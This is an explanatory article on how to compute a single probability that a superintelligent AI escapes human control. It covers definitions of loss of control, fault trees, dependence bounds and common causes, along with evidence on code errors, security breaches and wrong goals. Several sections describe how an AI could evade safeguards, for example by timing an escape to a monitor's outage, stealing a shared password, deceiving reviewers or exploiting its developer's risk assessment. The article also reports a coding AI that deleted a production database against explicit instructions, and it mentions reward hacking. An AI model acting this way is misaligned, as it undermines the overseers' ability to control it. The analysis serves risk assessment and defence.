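# Computing one escape probability for superintelligent AI from component risks

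## What would an escape probability be a probability of?

An escape probability is the chance, written as one percentage, that a superintelligent AI gets out of human control. Some AI safety researchers and campaigners want companies that build advanced AI to calculate this percentage, much as engineers calculate a reactor's failure rate. The best-known demand comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, who said in the Guardian article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that it is not enough for companies to feel good about safety: "They have to calculate the percentage." Tegmark calls the figure the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who estimated the odds of a runaway reaction before the first nuclear test.

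The simplest way to compute an escape probability is to estimate the chance of each separate way control could fail, then add or multiply the estimates. These component risks are a serious error in the code, somebody or something breaking through the security around the system, and goal misspecification, meaning that the objective the AI pursues in training differs from what its developers want. Risks like a security breach seem possible to estimate, but the combined number has to be the probability of a particular event, and people use "escape" to mean quite different events.

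### Which event

Superintelligence here means an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any human at every intellectual task and then design still better machines. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His definition is stricter than the one used here, as is the Guardian's, which requires an AI to be superior to human intelligence in all aspects. A system that beats every human at hacking and persuasion but is mediocre at judging poetry would fail both stricter definitions, and a probability tied to either would leave it out, however hard it was to contain.

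Loss of control means that an AI operates outside human control and there is no clear way to regain it. This wording is close to that of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible".

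The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly. The definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI model, and does not require the loss to last. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 is broader still, because it includes an AI merely operating beyond the scope its designers intended.

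*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the European wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the International AI Safety Report's wording, because people easily regained control. The probability that humans lose control of an AI at some point is therefore arguably already 100% under the European wording, but still an open question under the report's.

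"Escape" can refer to at least three events. The narrowest is that a system leaves a contained environment, for instance by copying itself to a server its developer does not run. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses something like this in a simulated wargame. One language model plays an AI that tries to break out of a fictional company, and after five simulated months another model judges whether it got away. The next is resistance to correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. It then concentrates on systems that seek power and resist oversight, on the grounds that recovery from these is hardest. The widest is the permanent disempowerment of humanity, including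 extinction.

These three events can happen separately. A system can leave its environment, and its developer can find and delete the copy the same afternoon. A system can resist correction without leaving the company's computers. People can also lose power permanently without any system escaping. Researchers call this last case passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives the example of a society that has depended on AI systems for so long that it has lost its survival skills or cannot collectively decide to switch the systems off. The Singapore Consensus includes passive loss in its definition. The loss-of-control section of the International AI Safety Report covers only active loss, where an AI undermines control, as do Uuk and colleagues. The three-part recipe fits this narrower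 definition, since passive loss requires no code error, no security breach and arguably no wrong goal. A developer who applied the recipe to the Singapore definition would therefore omit passive loss from the estimate.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that much of the literature discusses loss of control at length without defining control. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. One group may keep control of a situation in which another has lost it, and people can lose control of a minor process but keep control of what they care about most. The definition also implies that humans can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and can do so without any AI gaining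 it.

That is hard to reconcile with a single yes-or-no event, and other researchers have also begun to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date" and said that it covers a very wide spectrum. Stix and colleagues divide the spectrum into three levels. *Deviation* causes some harm but people contain it fairly easily, *bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and *strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 had an outcome concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Forecasters can still give a probability for something that varies by degree, such as the chance of a flood above two metres, but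 the probability depends on the threshold they choose.

### Which system, with what safeguards, for how long

The International AI Safety Report lists three conditions for active loss of control. The AI must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them against human control, and its deployment must give it the access and opportunity to do harm. Only the first two concern the AI itself. A model that answers customers' questions about parcels has fewer opportunities to do harm than the same model with permission to run code and rent cloud computers. An escape probability should therefore describe a model in a particular setting, with a stated set of permissions and safeguards, rather than the model alone.

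The stated safeguards also have to be the ones in force. The same report describes commercial pressure on companies to cut back on restrictions that are costly or slow to develop. If a company calculates its figure for a system with no internet access and connects the system six months later, the figure no longer describes that system.

An escape probability also depends on whose systems it covers. A company can at best estimate the probability for its own. A government or a member of the public may want to know the probability that at least one superintelligence escapes, from any developer. That probability is at least as high as the figure for a single company, and it depends on developers who may publish nothing.

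The period matters just as much, and here the mathematics is short. Engels and colleagues use *p* for the chance that control fails on one occasion, meaning one attempt to have trusted, weaker AIs supervise a stronger one. If such occasions come round at a regular interval τ, and one failure is permanent, the chance that humans still have control after time *t* is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

Suppose *p* is 1%, there is one occasion a month, and the risk on each occasion stays constant and does not depend on what happened before. The chance of having lost control is then about 11% after one year and about 70% after ten. It reaches 50% after 69 months, which Engels and colleagues call the control half-life. These figures all describe the same system and the same belief about it, so an escape probability is ambiguous without a unit such as "per occasion" or "per decade". Older industries state the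 unit. Engels and colleagues cite US limits of 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft fatalities and 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor core.

### Conditional on what

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. A commuter may be late for work on 5% of all days but on 90% of the days when the train does not come. The chance of being late when the train does not come is different from the chance that the train did not come on a day when the commuter was late, because the commuter can be late for other reasons, such as oversleeping.

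The most important condition for an escape probability is whether anyone builds a superintelligence at all. A researcher might think there is a 50% chance that someone builds one by 2040, and a 20% chance that it escapes by then if someone does. With the same beliefs, the researcher would answer 20% if asked for the chance of escape given superintelligence, and 10% (0.5 × 0.2) if asked for the chance that a superintelligence escapes by 2040.

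The reverse also happens, and it is harder to spot. A colleague who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2040 at only 12.5%, but the chance of escape if it arrives at 80%, also reports 10% overall. The two agree on the overall figure but disagree widely about how likely escape is once superintelligence exists. For a company that has already built such a system, the relevant figures are 20% and 80%.

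The multiplication also depends on how the event is defined. It gives the full probability only if the event requires superintelligence. If losing control to any AI counts, as Chin and colleagues would allow, the researcher also has to add the probability of losing control in futures without superintelligence. If that chance is 2% in the half of futures without superintelligence, the total rises from 10% to 11%.

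Published estimates rarely include these details. To show how far experts disagree, Engels and colleagues report that Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton regarded loss of control as the default outcome of superintelligence, that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at roughly 10% to 20%, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. They give no period or set of safeguards for any of these estimates. Some of the spread is surely real disagreement, but it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone how much comes from people answering different questions.

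### Frequency, credence or score

Even with the event, the system, the period and the condition all settled, a percentage can be three different kinds of thing.

A *frequency* is how often something happens in a set of cases. If 3 flights in 1,000 arrive without their luggage, the frequency is 0.3%, and anyone with the records can check it. No such records exist for the escape of a superintelligence. The Singapore Consensus accordingly describes assessing loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

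A *credence* is a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something. Someone with a credence of 20% in an event should regard a bet at four to one against it as fair. A credence can rest on a lot of evidence or very little, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Amodei's 10% to 20% is a credence. The 5% in the paper by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is a threshold for action, not an estimate. They argue that a 5% probability of the worst case would be enough to make the risk a security priority.

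A *score* ranks or grades things and need not match how often anything happens. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI behaviour, covering systems available up to mid-2025. They rated how well each study measured what it set out to measure, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They state that this verdict grades the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, so a reader who converted it to "about 10%" would be inventing the number. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5, which are also scores. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as likely to end in disaster.

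Numerical scores mislead more easily because they look like percentages. Stix and colleagues score their scenarios from 0 to 100 for severity and persistence, using economic damage as a stand-in for both. The scales are logarithmic, with 0 standing for one dollar and 100 for 550 trillion dollars. Damage of 1.4 billion dollars, their threshold for a national-level event, scores 62. A score of 50 means about 23 million dollars, less than a ten-millionth of the damage at 100. Stix and colleagues call the units arbitrary, but scores tend to be quoted without the method behind them, and a reader who hasn't seen it could take 50 to mean half as bad as 100.

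Some scores convert into probabilities. Engels and colleagues give AI overseers and their opponents Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The gap between two ratings determines each side's expected share of wins, so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 1 game in 11. The conversion works because they fitted the ratings to game results, and it holds for those games.

A calculation that combines code error, security breach and wrong goal can easily mix these kinds. A company might have counts of past software defects, a security team's credence about a breach, and a red-amber-green grade for how well it has specified the AI's goal. Multiplying a frequency by a credence gives a credence, which is legitimate as long as nobody presents it as a measurement. Multiplying either by a grade gives no meaningful result.

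### Independence

Any way of combining component risks also depends on how the components are related. Two failures are independent if learning that one occurred does not change the chance of the other. Suppose someone sets two alarm clocks, one running on a battery and the other on mains electricity. Finding one dead barely changes the chance that the other has stopped. But if both plug into the same socket, finding one dead makes it very likely that the other has stopped too, because a power cut would stop both. The power cut is a common cause, a single condition that makes several failures likely at once.

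For an AI developer, a hurried release could have the same effect as the power cut. A company that skips its reviews to beat a competitor will probably ship more code errors, leave more gaps in its security and spend less time checking what its system has learned to pursue. One failure can also directly make another more likely, since a system with the wrong goal may look for a code error that lets it escape. Independence means that the chance of a breach given a code error is the same as the chance of a breach overall. A developer who wants to multiply the two overall percentages has to show that this is true, and otherwise needs the conditional probability, which is usually harder to obtain.

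## What happens when component risks are added or multiplied?

Suppose a developer estimates that, over one year, a superintelligent AI has a 5% chance of a serious code error, a 10% chance of a security compromise and a 20% chance of goal misspecification. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The escape probability is 35%, 31.6% or 0.1%, depending on how the developer combines them. The right answer depends on how many of the failures must occur for the AI to escape, and on whether they tend to occur together.

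### Any one failure, or all of them

If any one of the three failures is enough for an escape, the simplest method is to add their probabilities, which gives 35%. This is exact only if two of the failures never happen in the same year. Otherwise the sum counts some futures twice, and with enough components it gives an impossible probability, such as 120% for six components at 20% each.

If the failures are independent, there is an exact formula. The AI stays under control only if there is no code error (95%), no security compromise (90%) and no mistake in the goal (80%), so the chance of escape is

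1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 31.6%

The difference of 3.4 percentage points comes from double counting, which has almost no effect when the risks are small. Risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% add up to 0.6%, and the formula gives 0.599%, so engineers who work with very reliable parts often just add the risks.

If an escape requires all three failures and they are independent, the developer should multiply their probabilities, which gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%. This treats the components as layers of protection, where a wrong goal does no harm unless the code and the security also fail. The result is 316 times lower than 31.6%, although both calculations use the same three estimates. The right calculation depends on how escapes happen, which can't be determined from the estimates.

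Real pathways usually mix the two rules. An AI with the wrong goal might need only a code error or a security compromise to escape, while an AI with the right goal would have no reason to use either. The chance of escape is then 0.20 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90), or 2.9%. But an intruder might be able to retrain the AI to pursue a new goal, so that a security compromise would be enough by itself. If the only other route is a wrong goal combined with a code error, the chance of escape rises to 10.9%.

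Engineers draw such structures as fault trees, diagrams that connect basic failures to an overall failure through "and" gates and "or" gates. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains how to reduce a tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that cause the overall failure. The 2.9% tree has two cut sets: a wrong goal with a code error, and a wrong goal with a security compromise. To draw a fault tree, a developer must at least write down which combinations lead to the overall failure, and a critic can then object to a particular branch.

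### When nobody knows how the failures are related

A developer who can't show that the failures are independent can still work out the lowest and highest chances of escape that fit the estimates. For example, the estimates might be 5% for a code error, 10% for a security compromise and 20% for a wrong goal, with any one failure being enough for escape. The chance of escape is lowest, at 20%, if code errors and compromises happen only when the goal is also wrong. It is highest, at 35%, if no two failures ever happen together, because the three estimates then add up.

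If an escape requires all three, the most it can be is 5%, because only 5 futures contain a code error. It can also be zero, since the three groups need not overlap at all. In general,

max(a, b, c) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, a + b + c)

max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ P(all three) ≤ min(a, b, c)

The lower limit in the last line follows from the same counting. The share of futures in which at least one safeguard holds is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) + (1 − c), and all three fail in the rest. With small risks this limit is zero, but if each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, all three must fail together in at least 70% of futures.

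These dependence bounds go back to the mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) explains that no narrower range follows from the component probabilities alone. It also gives formulas for cases where at least a given number of failures must occur, such as two out of three.

| What an escape requires | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
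|---|---|---|---|
| Any one failure | 31.6% | 20% | 35% |
| Any two failures | 3.3% | 0% | 15% |
| A wrong goal and either other failure | 2.9% | 0% | 15% |
| All three failures | 0.1% | 0% | 5% |

When any one failure is enough for an escape, adding the component risks can overstate the total risk but not understate it, and here the overstatement is less than a factor of two. When an escape requires all three failures, multiplying gives a figure close to the bottom of the possible range, and the true risk could be 50 times higher. A developer who multiplies without evidence that the failures are independent is therefore reporting nearly the lowest risk consistent with the component estimates.

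This mistake is common outside AI. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, notes that analysts often assume independence and seldom examine that assumption, which can make the range of plausible outcomes look too narrow. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) describes a fault tree for a pressure tank whose original assumptions, including independence, led to an underestimate of the chance of failure.

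### Common causes

Multiplying failure probabilities is least accurate when one condition weakens every safeguard at once. In another invented case, a company relies on three safeguards: software that monitors the AI, a sealed-off computing environment, and human reviewers who approve its actions. The AI escapes only if all three fail. There is a 10% chance that the AI is strategically capable, meaning it can work out how the safeguards operate and plan around them. Each safeguard fails 90% of the time if the AI is strategically capable and 1% of the time if it isn't. In either situation, the safeguards fail independently of one another.

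Each safeguard's overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 9.9%. Multiplying 9.9% by itself three times gives about 0.1%. But the true chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 7.3%

This is about 75 times higher, even though the failure probability of each safeguard was estimated correctly. The error comes from ignoring that one failure makes the others more likely. If the monitor fails, the chance that the AI is strategically capable rises from 10% to 91%, so the chance that the sealed environment fails too is about 82%, not 9.9%. If both fail, the chance that the reviewers also fail is about 90%. Multiplying 9.9%, 82% and 90% gives the correct 7.3%, because each number is conditional on the failures before it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same kind of chain of conditional steps to estimate the risk from power-seeking AI.

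More safeguards of the same kind barely help. A fourth would lower the risk from 7.3% to 6.6%, and ten would leave it at 3.5%. A less reliable safeguard can reduce the risk much more if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the company replaces the reviewers with a device that fails 20% of the time regardless of the AI's abilities. The device fails twice as often as the reviewers did, but the risk of escape drops to 1.6%.

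Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make an AI pursue the goals they intend. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent and 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and having weaker systems supervise stronger ones are three of the techniques that are cheapest to use today, and they share at least five of the seven weaknesses. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It gives a reason to expect techniques to fail together but doesn't measure how often they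 do.

Measurements do exist for AI systems that check claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 language models judge the same true and false statements and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. They use the formula

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found that pairs jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, when independence would have predicted 5.4%. The errors were positively correlated in every combination of models and test material they examined with this method.

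The average correlation was 0.28, well below the 0.80 between any two safeguards in the invented case. At 0.28, two safeguards that each fail 9.9% of the time would both fail 3.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent and 8.1% in the invented case. But the models in the experiment judged fixed statements that nobody had designed to fool them, and a superintelligence trying to escape would be a much harder test.

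Using different models doesn't fully prevent shared mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the errors were less correlated, but the rate of shared mistakes hardly changed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so overseers' errors could become more dependent as the overseers improve.

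### An adversary that looks for the weakest point

An intelligent adversary creates dependence even between safeguards that have nothing in common. Unlike a fire, an AI that is trying to escape can study its safeguards and decide where, when and how to act. The best worked examples come from terrorism research. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and succeed 60% of the time.

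Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. The overall chance of success is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. The estimates for A and B were both correct, but it was a mistake to assume the attacker would choose between them before doing any research.

This also changes what the defender should do. In Brown and Cox's example, a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. Splitting the defences between A and B saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 from putting all the defences on B.

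Timing has a similar effect. Suppose a monitor is offline 1% of the time. An AI that acts at random times will escape its notice 1% of the time, but an AI that knows the maintenance schedule can wait and escape notice every time. Engineers use the term "probability of failure on demand" for the chance that a safeguard fails when people need it. For a water pump, this may be close to the share of time the pump is out of order, because emergencies usually happen regardless of whether the pump is working. For a safeguard against an adversary that can wait for an outage, it can be much higher than the share of time the safeguard is down.

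An adversary can also attack several safeguards at once. If the monitor and the sealed environment depend on the same administrator's password, stealing it defeats both. A convincing false explanation might deceive both the human reviewers and an AI monitor. The developer's three component risks are also connected if an AI with the wrong goal looks for the other two weaknesses. The 5% and 10% may be reasonable averages, but the correct product uses the much higher probabilities that apply when the goal is wrong.

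The estimate can change the risk. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who reads the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. An AI with access to its developer's risk assessment could use it in the same way.

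An adversary can still be modelled. Brown and Cox recommend including what the attacker might learn in the model, and choosing the defences that do best in the worst case when the attacker's probabilities are unknown. They also note that better information can sometimes make an attack less likely. An attacker who can check both plans in advance has a 28% chance of finding that neither works, and so not attacking. The argument also applies only to the extent that an AI plans against its safeguards, which a developer must also estimate.

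### How engineers model dependence

The nuclear industry has dealt with common causes for decades, because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators that can fail together. The usual method is to count past failures and calculate what share of them involved more than one component. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, explain the version that US reactor studies mostly use. In a group of *m* similar components, the alpha factor for *k* failures is

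αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where *nₖ* is the number of past events in which exactly *k* components failed from the same cause. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, the factor for two pumps failing together is 0.0107, or roughly 1 event in 93.

If each pump in a pair fails once in every 1,000 attempts to use it (an illustrative figure), multiplication predicts that both will fail together once in a million attempts. An alpha factor of just 0.0107 raises that to about 21 times.

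The factors depend heavily on the cause of failure and the component. For the same pumps, the factor for environmental causes such as fire or debris is 0.0347, about three times the overall figure. The starting estimates for strainers were two to three times as high as the general ones. An AI developer therefore can't simply borrow a factor from pumps, or assume that a factor measured for one kind of safeguard applies to another.

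The method also needs a long record of failures, and reactors now have fewer of them. Ma and colleagues report 164 common-cause events at US plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, of which just 2 were complete failures of the whole group. They warn that this will make the factors harder to estimate. A superintelligence has no operating record. Developers could count joint failures of safeguards on today's systems, but they would have to argue that the same ratios hold against a far more capable AI. In the common-cause example, a company that had tested its three safeguards only against AI that wasn't strategically capable would measure a 1% failure rate for each, multiply the rates, and report a risk of one in a million, which could be far too low for a more capable AI.

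A Bayesian network is a more flexible tool. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The example with three safeguards is a small Bayesian network, with arrows from the AI's strategic capability to the monitor, the sealed environment and the reviewers. It takes seven numbers: the 10% chance that the AI is capable, and two failure rates for each safeguard, one if the AI is capable and one if it isn't. The network can be used to calculate both the 7.3% and the updated probabilities after each failure, such as the 91% chance that the AI is capable once the monitor has failed.

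The number of estimates grows quickly as causes are added. If a hurried release can also weaken every safeguard, each safeguard needs four failure rates instead of two, and the network needs 14 numbers. A safeguard with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, would need 1,024 failure rates. Analysts can reduce this number by assuming that causes act separately, but that again assumes a kind of independence. The most important numbers are also the hardest to estimate. Nobody has data on how often human reviewers fail against a strategically capable superintelligence, so that failure rate has to be somebody's credence.

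### Accidents in which nothing fails

Some safety engineers think adding or multiplying component risks is the wrong starting point. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that fault trees, bow-tie diagrams and standard probabilistic risk assessment rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents "that are no longer complete". Accidents can come from the way components interact, even when every component works as intended. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control rather than of reliable parts.

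Suppose a company's monitor is designed to report suspicious software changes within 30 minutes. It works as specified, taking the full 30 minutes, and a reviewer responds to every report at once. An AI agent correctly follows its instructions and makes a change that removes the company's ability to shut the agent down. The change takes effect within five minutes. The code has no errors, nobody has breached security, and the agent has the goal the developers wanted. The developers have still lost control, because the change takes effect before the monitor reports it.

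In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found this kind of problem when they used public documents to analyse how a typical AI company might use a coding agent internally. They identified a 30-minute monitoring delay as a possible weakness because an agent can act so quickly. They also found a named authority that could expand an AI's deployment before an audit, but no named authority that could restrict it. Neither problem is a failed component, so a list of component failures would omit both. The researchers had no access to any company's internal operations, so they present these as examples of what the method can reveal rather than as findings about a particular company.

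STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that goes with STAMP. Analysts first map who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback those controllers receive. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes the next step, in which analysts ask whether each control action could be unsafe because someone omits it, does it incorrectly, does it at the wrong time or continues it for the wrong length of time. For the monitor, one such question is whether a shutdown order can arrive too late.

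Such interactions also undermine the dependence bounds. Suppose that in futures with no code error, no security compromise and no wrong goal, there is still a 10% chance that the AI escapes through some unforeseen interaction. If any one of the three failures is also enough for escape, and the failures are independent, the total is 31.6% + 0.1 × 68.4%, or 38.4%. This exceeds the supposed maximum of 35% because the bounds allow for every possible relationship between the listed failures but leave out escape routes that aren't on the list.

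Defenders of probabilistic models can fairly reply that a richer model can include interactions. An analyst can add "the AI acts faster than the monitor reports" as an event in a fault tree, or compare the likely speeds of the two directly. Ma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for digital control systems in reactors, where one failure can affect many pieces of equipment. They say analysts should represent these connections explicitly rather than cover them with a general factor. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) proposes extending bow-tie diagrams, which trace threats through safeguards to an accident and its consequences, so that they can represent complex systems.

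This answers the claim that probability cannot describe interactions, but an analyst has to think of an interaction before adding it to the model. STPA can help with that, but Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably produce different lists of hazards from the same material, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* calls it an open question whether its framework applies to superintelligence. STPA also doesn't produce a probability. Carlucci and colleagues chose it partly because they thought the inputs needed to calculate a probability were missing: there is no agreed way to break loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophe to count, and no mature test of whether an AI is inclined to cause one. A developer can use STPA to find the missing branches of a fault tree, but still has to estimate a probability for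 each.

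## Can code errors, security breaches and wrong goals each be given a number?

The 5%, 10% and 20% in the earlier examples were made up. To replace them with real estimates, a developer needs something to count for each component and the total number of occasions to divide that count by. Software engineers have counted defects for decades, and security teams can count break-ins and test results, but nobody has settled what to count for a wrong goal.

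### Code errors

Code errors are usually measured in defects per thousand lines of code. *Probability Priors*, an online guide that suggests starting estimates for how often AI components fail, puts the rate at about 0.1 to 1 for software in everyday use. It cites industry data but no particular study. At that rate, a system of a million lines would contain about 100 to 1,000 defects.

Defect records give a count of flaws, but most defects, such as a button in the wrong place, do little harm. To get from the count to an escape probability, the developer also has to know how likely each defect is to give the AI a way out. Suppose there are 1,000 defects, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 1%. If the chance per defect is 1 in 1,000, the total is about 63%. Defect records don't contain the chance per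 defect, which also rises with the AI's abilities, because a more capable system can exploit flaws that a weaker one would never notice.

The unit of a failure rate can also mislead. *Probability Priors* estimates that well-tested conventional code fails 0.01% of the times it runs. A safeguard that checks every action of a busy AI might run 100,000 times a day, and would then fail ten times a day.

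Formal verification offers more than testing because it proves mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, which a team in Australia proved correct in 2009. But the original proof assumed that the processor and the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, worked correctly. A proof also can't show that the specification itself is right, so the monitor in the earlier example, which took 30 minutes to report a change, would have passed verification.

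The largest gap is the AI model itself. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, not from instructions that somebody wrote. Nobody has a mathematical specification of "pursues the goals its developers want", so nobody can prove that a model meets it. Verification could make certain errors in the surrounding software extremely unlikely without changing the estimate for the model's goals.

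Some serious mistakes are in a system's settings rather than its code. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, ran tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, but a mistake in the settings let the models reach the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using AI models to look for such mistakes in a trial copy of its research platform, and found a previously unknown one that allowed an intruder to impersonate other users. A developer who counts only defects per thousand lines of code would miss both mistakes.

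### Security breaches

Breach records give the number of reported break-ins per organisation per year. An insurer can use this rate to price a policy for a dental chain, but it is much less useful to a developer who needs the chance that an AI already inside the system gets out. The records leave out undiscovered breaches, few of the victims are AI companies, and most of the attackers were people trying to get in.

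Breach rates can also change within weeks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. By 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting a marked rise since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). A developer who calculated a yearly rate from data up to September would have had to revise it two months later.

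Tests on simulated networks come closer to giving security breaches a number. Testers give an AI model a foothold in an imitation company network and measure the share of attempts in which it takes over the rest without human help. AISI's hardest such network is called Zero Energy. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had been through a security review, and its builders had not planted a way in.

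On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, but GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 because an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth.

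This doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra has a 100% chance of breaking into a real company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions all made success more likely than it would be against a well-defended company, but nobody has measured by how much.

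The success rate also depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through Zero Energy, had consistently taken over an earlier AISI network, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) of a separate set of 226 hacking challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The newer model's success rate was about two and a half times the older one's on these challenges, while on Zero Energy the change was from never succeeding to always succeeding. Before using a figure from either test, a developer would have to argue that the test resembles its own defences.

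Whichever test the developer chose, the figure would soon have been wrong. In late August 2026, when OpenAI was still describing Astra as an upcoming model, a company that used GPT-5.6 Sol's record on Zero Energy to estimate its security component would have put it close to zero. By December, the same test gave close to 100% for OpenAI's newer models. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Defences also improve, partly because AI can find weaknesses for defenders, as it did on AISI's platform. An old estimate could be too high or too low, so a developer can't rely on it without repeating the test.

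### Wrong goals

Wrong goals have no agreed unit of measurement. A developer could measure the share of tasks on which an AI does something its developers didn't want, the share of AI agents that ever do so, or the share of training runs that produce a model inclined to do so. A model could easily have a rate of 1% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

*Probability Priors* puts the chance of "defection", meaning intentional misbehaviour, at 1% for general language models and about 14% for AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. The estimate for agents is a probability curve, a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 50, with a 90% range from 6.6% to 23%. This is roughly what someone would believe after seeing 8 defections in 58 trials, but nobody ran those trials. The guide labels the estimate speculative and says that most of its figures are extrapolations, but giving the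 range to a decimal place makes it look like an experimental result.

Developers can instead count certain kinds of behaviour. A common one is reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score without doing the task as its developers intended. Modern models write out their reasoning before they act, and the shortcut often appears in that reasoning, so developers can search for it.

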